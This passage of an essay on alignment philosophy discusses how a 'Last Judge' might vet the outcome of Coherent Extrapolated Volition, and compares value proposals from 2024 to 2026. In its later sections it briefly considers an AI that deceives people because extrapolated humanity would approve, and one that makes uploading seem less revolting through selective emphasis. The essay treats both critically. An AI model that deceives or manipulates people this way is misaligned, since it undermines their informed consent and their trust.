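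A judge who can veto outcomes that disgust her may block moral growth, but without that veto a failed extrapolation may go undetected, since a world that had gone badly wrong would presumably disgust her too. Choosing a more tolerant judge doesn't solve this, because she would also block fewer bad futures. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 possible futures are good and 20 are bad, and that a judge blocks whatever disgusts her. An easily disgusted judge blocks 76 good futures and 19 bad ones. A tolerant judge blocks 8 good ones and 2 bad ones. A discerning judge also blocks 8 good ones, but she blocks 18 bad ones.

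| Judge | Good futures blocked | Bad futures approved | Approved futures that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily revolted | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 80% |
| Tolerant of nearly everything | 8 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| Discerning | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97% |

Approval from either of the first two judges is no evidence that a future is good, because 80 percent of the futures were good before anyone judged them. Greater tolerance only replaces one kind of error with another. The programmers need the discerning judge, but they can't recognise her without some idea of which futures are good, so their choice of judge partly determines the verdict. A programmer who would welcome a world of uploads will think a candidate narrow-minded if it disgusts her, while one who agrees with Tom will think her callous if it doesn't.

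In *Eutopia is Scary*, a January 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky suggests what a better judge might be like. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin is probably forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved, but he would still be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". A judge who can approve of a future despite his disgust is more useful than one who never feels any. However, Franklin could presumably approve because he already valued things like health and useful inventions, and the new century had more of them. He would be a less reliable judge of a future in which people had come to value different things.

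Yudkowsky also tried to imagine a better world in which he would feel out of place. This made him realise that he had been making his earlier proposals sound safe and reassuring. He concedes that most frightening futures aren't good, so a judge can't treat her horror as a sign of success. But if a good future is *guaranteed* to horrify her, she should also worry about a future that doesn't, since it may be bad in a way that looks pleasant.

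Yudkowsky's advice to other people's programmers shows how little he trusts anyone's present reactions. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are skilled and cautious enough to build a CEV and who dread ruining the future of Islam. If they needed a Last Judge to inspect the outcome, he would tell them to add safeguards so that they didn't discover that everybody will end up an atheist. He would rather they imagined Islam triumphant and felt no temptation to meddle. He says he follows the same advice himself, which implies that if CEV leads to a world of uploads, Kass should not find out. But safeguards that hide every outcome that might tempt people to intervene will also hide the failures that the judge is there to catch.

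### A story with two endings

Yudkowsky's short science fiction novel *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) puts the reader in something like the judge's position. A human expedition meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their young, but they value logic and are willing to debate. The Super Happy People want to abolish suffering and would alter human minds to do it.

A Baby-Eater serving as Last Judge would presumably be revolted by a future in which nobody ate children, however carefully he reasoned. Human readers are revolted by the Baby-Eaters, and few would want to outgrow that reaction. The Super Happy People are a harder test because the humans they alter enjoy the resulting future and, if a judge asked, would say they didn't mind.

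The humans in the story have changed too. Their society has legalised rape, which is also one of the possible shocks in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. In the comments on *Interlude with the Confessor*, the fourth part of the story, one reader suggested that such a law might be fine if everyone could carry a small and very effective security robot. Others took the law as proof that this future was a dystopia. Most people would want a Last Judge to reject legal rape, and would think less of one tolerant enough to accept it.

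They can give a reason that doesn't depend on disgust, namely that rape is done to someone who doesn't consent. This suggests that the judge would do better to ask whether anyone in a future has to undergo something against their will than whether that future revolts her. By that test, the abolitionists of 1800 would have had to accept interracial marriage between willing couples. Compulsory uploading fails, and so does altering humans who object beforehand. Voluntary uploading passes, unless it kills people who wrongly expect to survive.

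The test is an improvement, but it isn't neutral, because it assumes a liberal view of consent. Yudkowsky, by contrast, refuses to write even a bill of rights into the procedure. The test also depends on who counts as somebody, which many Americans in 1800 got badly wrong, and it doesn't help much with people who can't consent. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that extrapolates infants individually and turns them into strange superintelligent infants who never become human adults. In that case, the judge would see the grieving parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down.

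Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* also disagreed about its two endings, which differ over whether humanity lets itself be altered. According to the fan wiki All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, many readers think the "Normal Ending" is better than the "True Ending", against the author's apparent intention. Although these readers live in the same period and have read the same story, they would give opposite answers as Last Judge. A panel of judges would make the verdict depend less on one person's disgust, but somebody would have to choose the panel and decide how many members could block an outcome.

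### Infallible or circular

A person faces the judge's problem on a smaller scale when she decides which idealization of herself to trust. She can't check a procedure against the right answer if, as Carlsmith assumes, the procedure determines which answer is right. He considers several ways of choosing a procedure and finds problems with each.

She could try to choose a procedure without relying on anyone's attitudes, for instance by requiring full information. But the facts don't determine whether she should consult her reactions when she is calm or when her emotions are strong, and this choice makes a great difference to disgust.

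Someone could instead rely on their present attitudes to choose the procedure, but this makes those attitudes infallible. Suppose Tom is revolted by enhancement and now endorses a procedure in which he learns all the facts, reflects for fifty years and lives among all sorts of people. He then discovers that it would leave him content with enhancement. He might reasonably treat this as evidence against the procedure, as a person may reject a principle because it has a terrible consequence. If his earlier endorsement is final, he has no standing to object. But if he may reject any procedure that removes his revulsion, the revulsion becomes infallible.

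The remaining option is to let an *idealized* Tom choose the procedure, but this is circular because somebody has to idealize him first. Like the enlarged Helen, he will probably approve of whatever changed him. He will praise his fifty years of reflection whether he came to like enhancement or spent those years among people who shared his revulsion.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Tom examine every step for a thousand years, he can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why they don't take a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

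Yudkowsky proposes to avoid the circularity by having each slightly wiser version of a person redefine wisdom for the next. This is better than either simple option, because Tom's present attitudes determine only where the process begins, and later versions of him can overrule them. But his starting point may still determine the result, as it did for Helen when repeated questioning left her with two possible stable answers.

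Carlsmith would let each person decide how far to trust an idealized self. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self and the procedure that produced it. This is good advice for someone who consults idealized selves one at a time and can change his mind, but it helps much less once an AI has started to act on the result for everyone.

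CEV is meant to return the decision to people eventually. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over when people are wise enough that their decisions no longer conflict so badly with their volitions. This is an odd arrangement for Tom, because while he rejects what his extrapolated self wants, the conflict is a reason not to let his vote decide, and he gets full control only when he has largely stopped disagreeing.

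### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

Recent writers on AI have mostly moved away from the hope of using one procedure to find out what everyone would want. Their proposals concern values in general, so the consequences for Helen, Ruth and Tom have to be inferred.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise CEV for suggesting that moral disagreements all come from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They see a society as people who may disagree fundamentally but can live together because they have courts, legislatures and shared norms for settling conflicts. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who denied that people start with a shared core morality and add local customs to it. On this view, people start with the whole morality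 of their own culture, and they feel violations of its local parts as strongly as violations of the parts other cultures share.

If this is right, neither Tom nor an AI can tell from the intensity of his revulsion whether other cultures would share it on reflection. That is a problem for Yudkowsky's original rules, which gave more weight to wishes backed by strong emotion. On Leibo and colleagues' approach, an AI would need to help find an arrangement that Tom and Helen's sister could both tolerate, and to keep whichever of them lost from giving up on the society that decided against them. It wouldn't need to find out whether the revulsion survives idealization.

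The criticism is somewhat unfair to CEV. In Leibo and colleagues' reading of the al-Qaeda story, the terrorists and an atheist programmer discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's essay, the two sides agree on a procedure, and he says he doesn't know whether projects like theirs would still have something to fight over. He also accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. The alternative has a serious weakness too, because an arrangement acceptable to the recognised parties of 1800 might have excluded slaves. Leibo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that people once considered slavery appropriate.

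*Societal and technological progress* (2025) develops a similar view. It rejects what it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and treats disagreements between people as basic and lasting rather than as steps toward agreement. The paper compares this to geometry, where different axioms about parallel lines produce different but consistent systems. A designer who accepts the comparison would stop treating lasting disagreement about what is revolting as a sign that the AI hasn't extrapolated far enough. But the choice of axiom isn't quite as free as in geometry, because whether people would converge on a particular question is partly a matter of fact.

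In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They name CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. In their view, users and communities should decide what a system helps them pursue. They distinguish guidance a person has consented to, such as help living up to her own higher-order goals, from goals that experts impose on her.

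This suits Ruth and Tom well. Ruth could ask an AI to help her get over her revulsion at Anton, and Tom could ask one to help him keep his. Helen, who can't decide which kind of person to be, could put the question off. Nobody would need a Last Judge for their private choices, since each of them could see how things were going and stop. Choices made by communities are harder. A village that regards uploads as abominations might choose a system that keeps its children revolted by them, without the children's consent. Tom would also still disagree with Helen's sister about whether anyone may upload.

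Developers already have to make some of these choices for today's models. In constitutional AI, as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, a model evaluates and revises its own answers against a written charter of principles. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026. A variant of the method collects the principles through public deliberation, so that people can revise them as their views change. Public deliberation includes more people than a company's staff, but people disgusted by something may well write their disgust into the charter. They would then have to reconsider it in later revisions, whereas extrapolation was supposed to account for such reconsideration in advance.

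Kazeev and Phan want some constraints on AI that nobody's wishes can override, including extrapolated ones. They want AI to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they call these requirements a floor. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so if it concluded that idealized humanity approves of some kindly deception, it would deceive people, whereas an AI with their floor would not. Above the floor, they want AI to adapt to people's different values rather than guess at humanity's final ones.

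The honesty constraint would stop an AI from telling Helen a soothing lie about uploading, even if her extrapolated self would have thanked the AI for it. But Kazeev and Phan allow an AI the same freedom as an honest clinician, who may choose what to emphasise and when to mention it. This is a lot of freedom where disgust is concerned, because an AI that described the new life first and the brain slices later could make uploading much less revolting without saying anything false.

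Their floor is also less help with revulsion at other people than they seem to expect. They use the widespread rejection of homosexuality to argue that AI should not simply reproduce local values. By their own criterion, however, a disagreement about values is legitimate if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and if an AI could adopt either side without breaking the constraints. Accuracy rules out the claim that homosexuality is a disease. But a man who says only that homosexuality revolts him and that he would rather not see it hasn't made a factual claim an AI could check.
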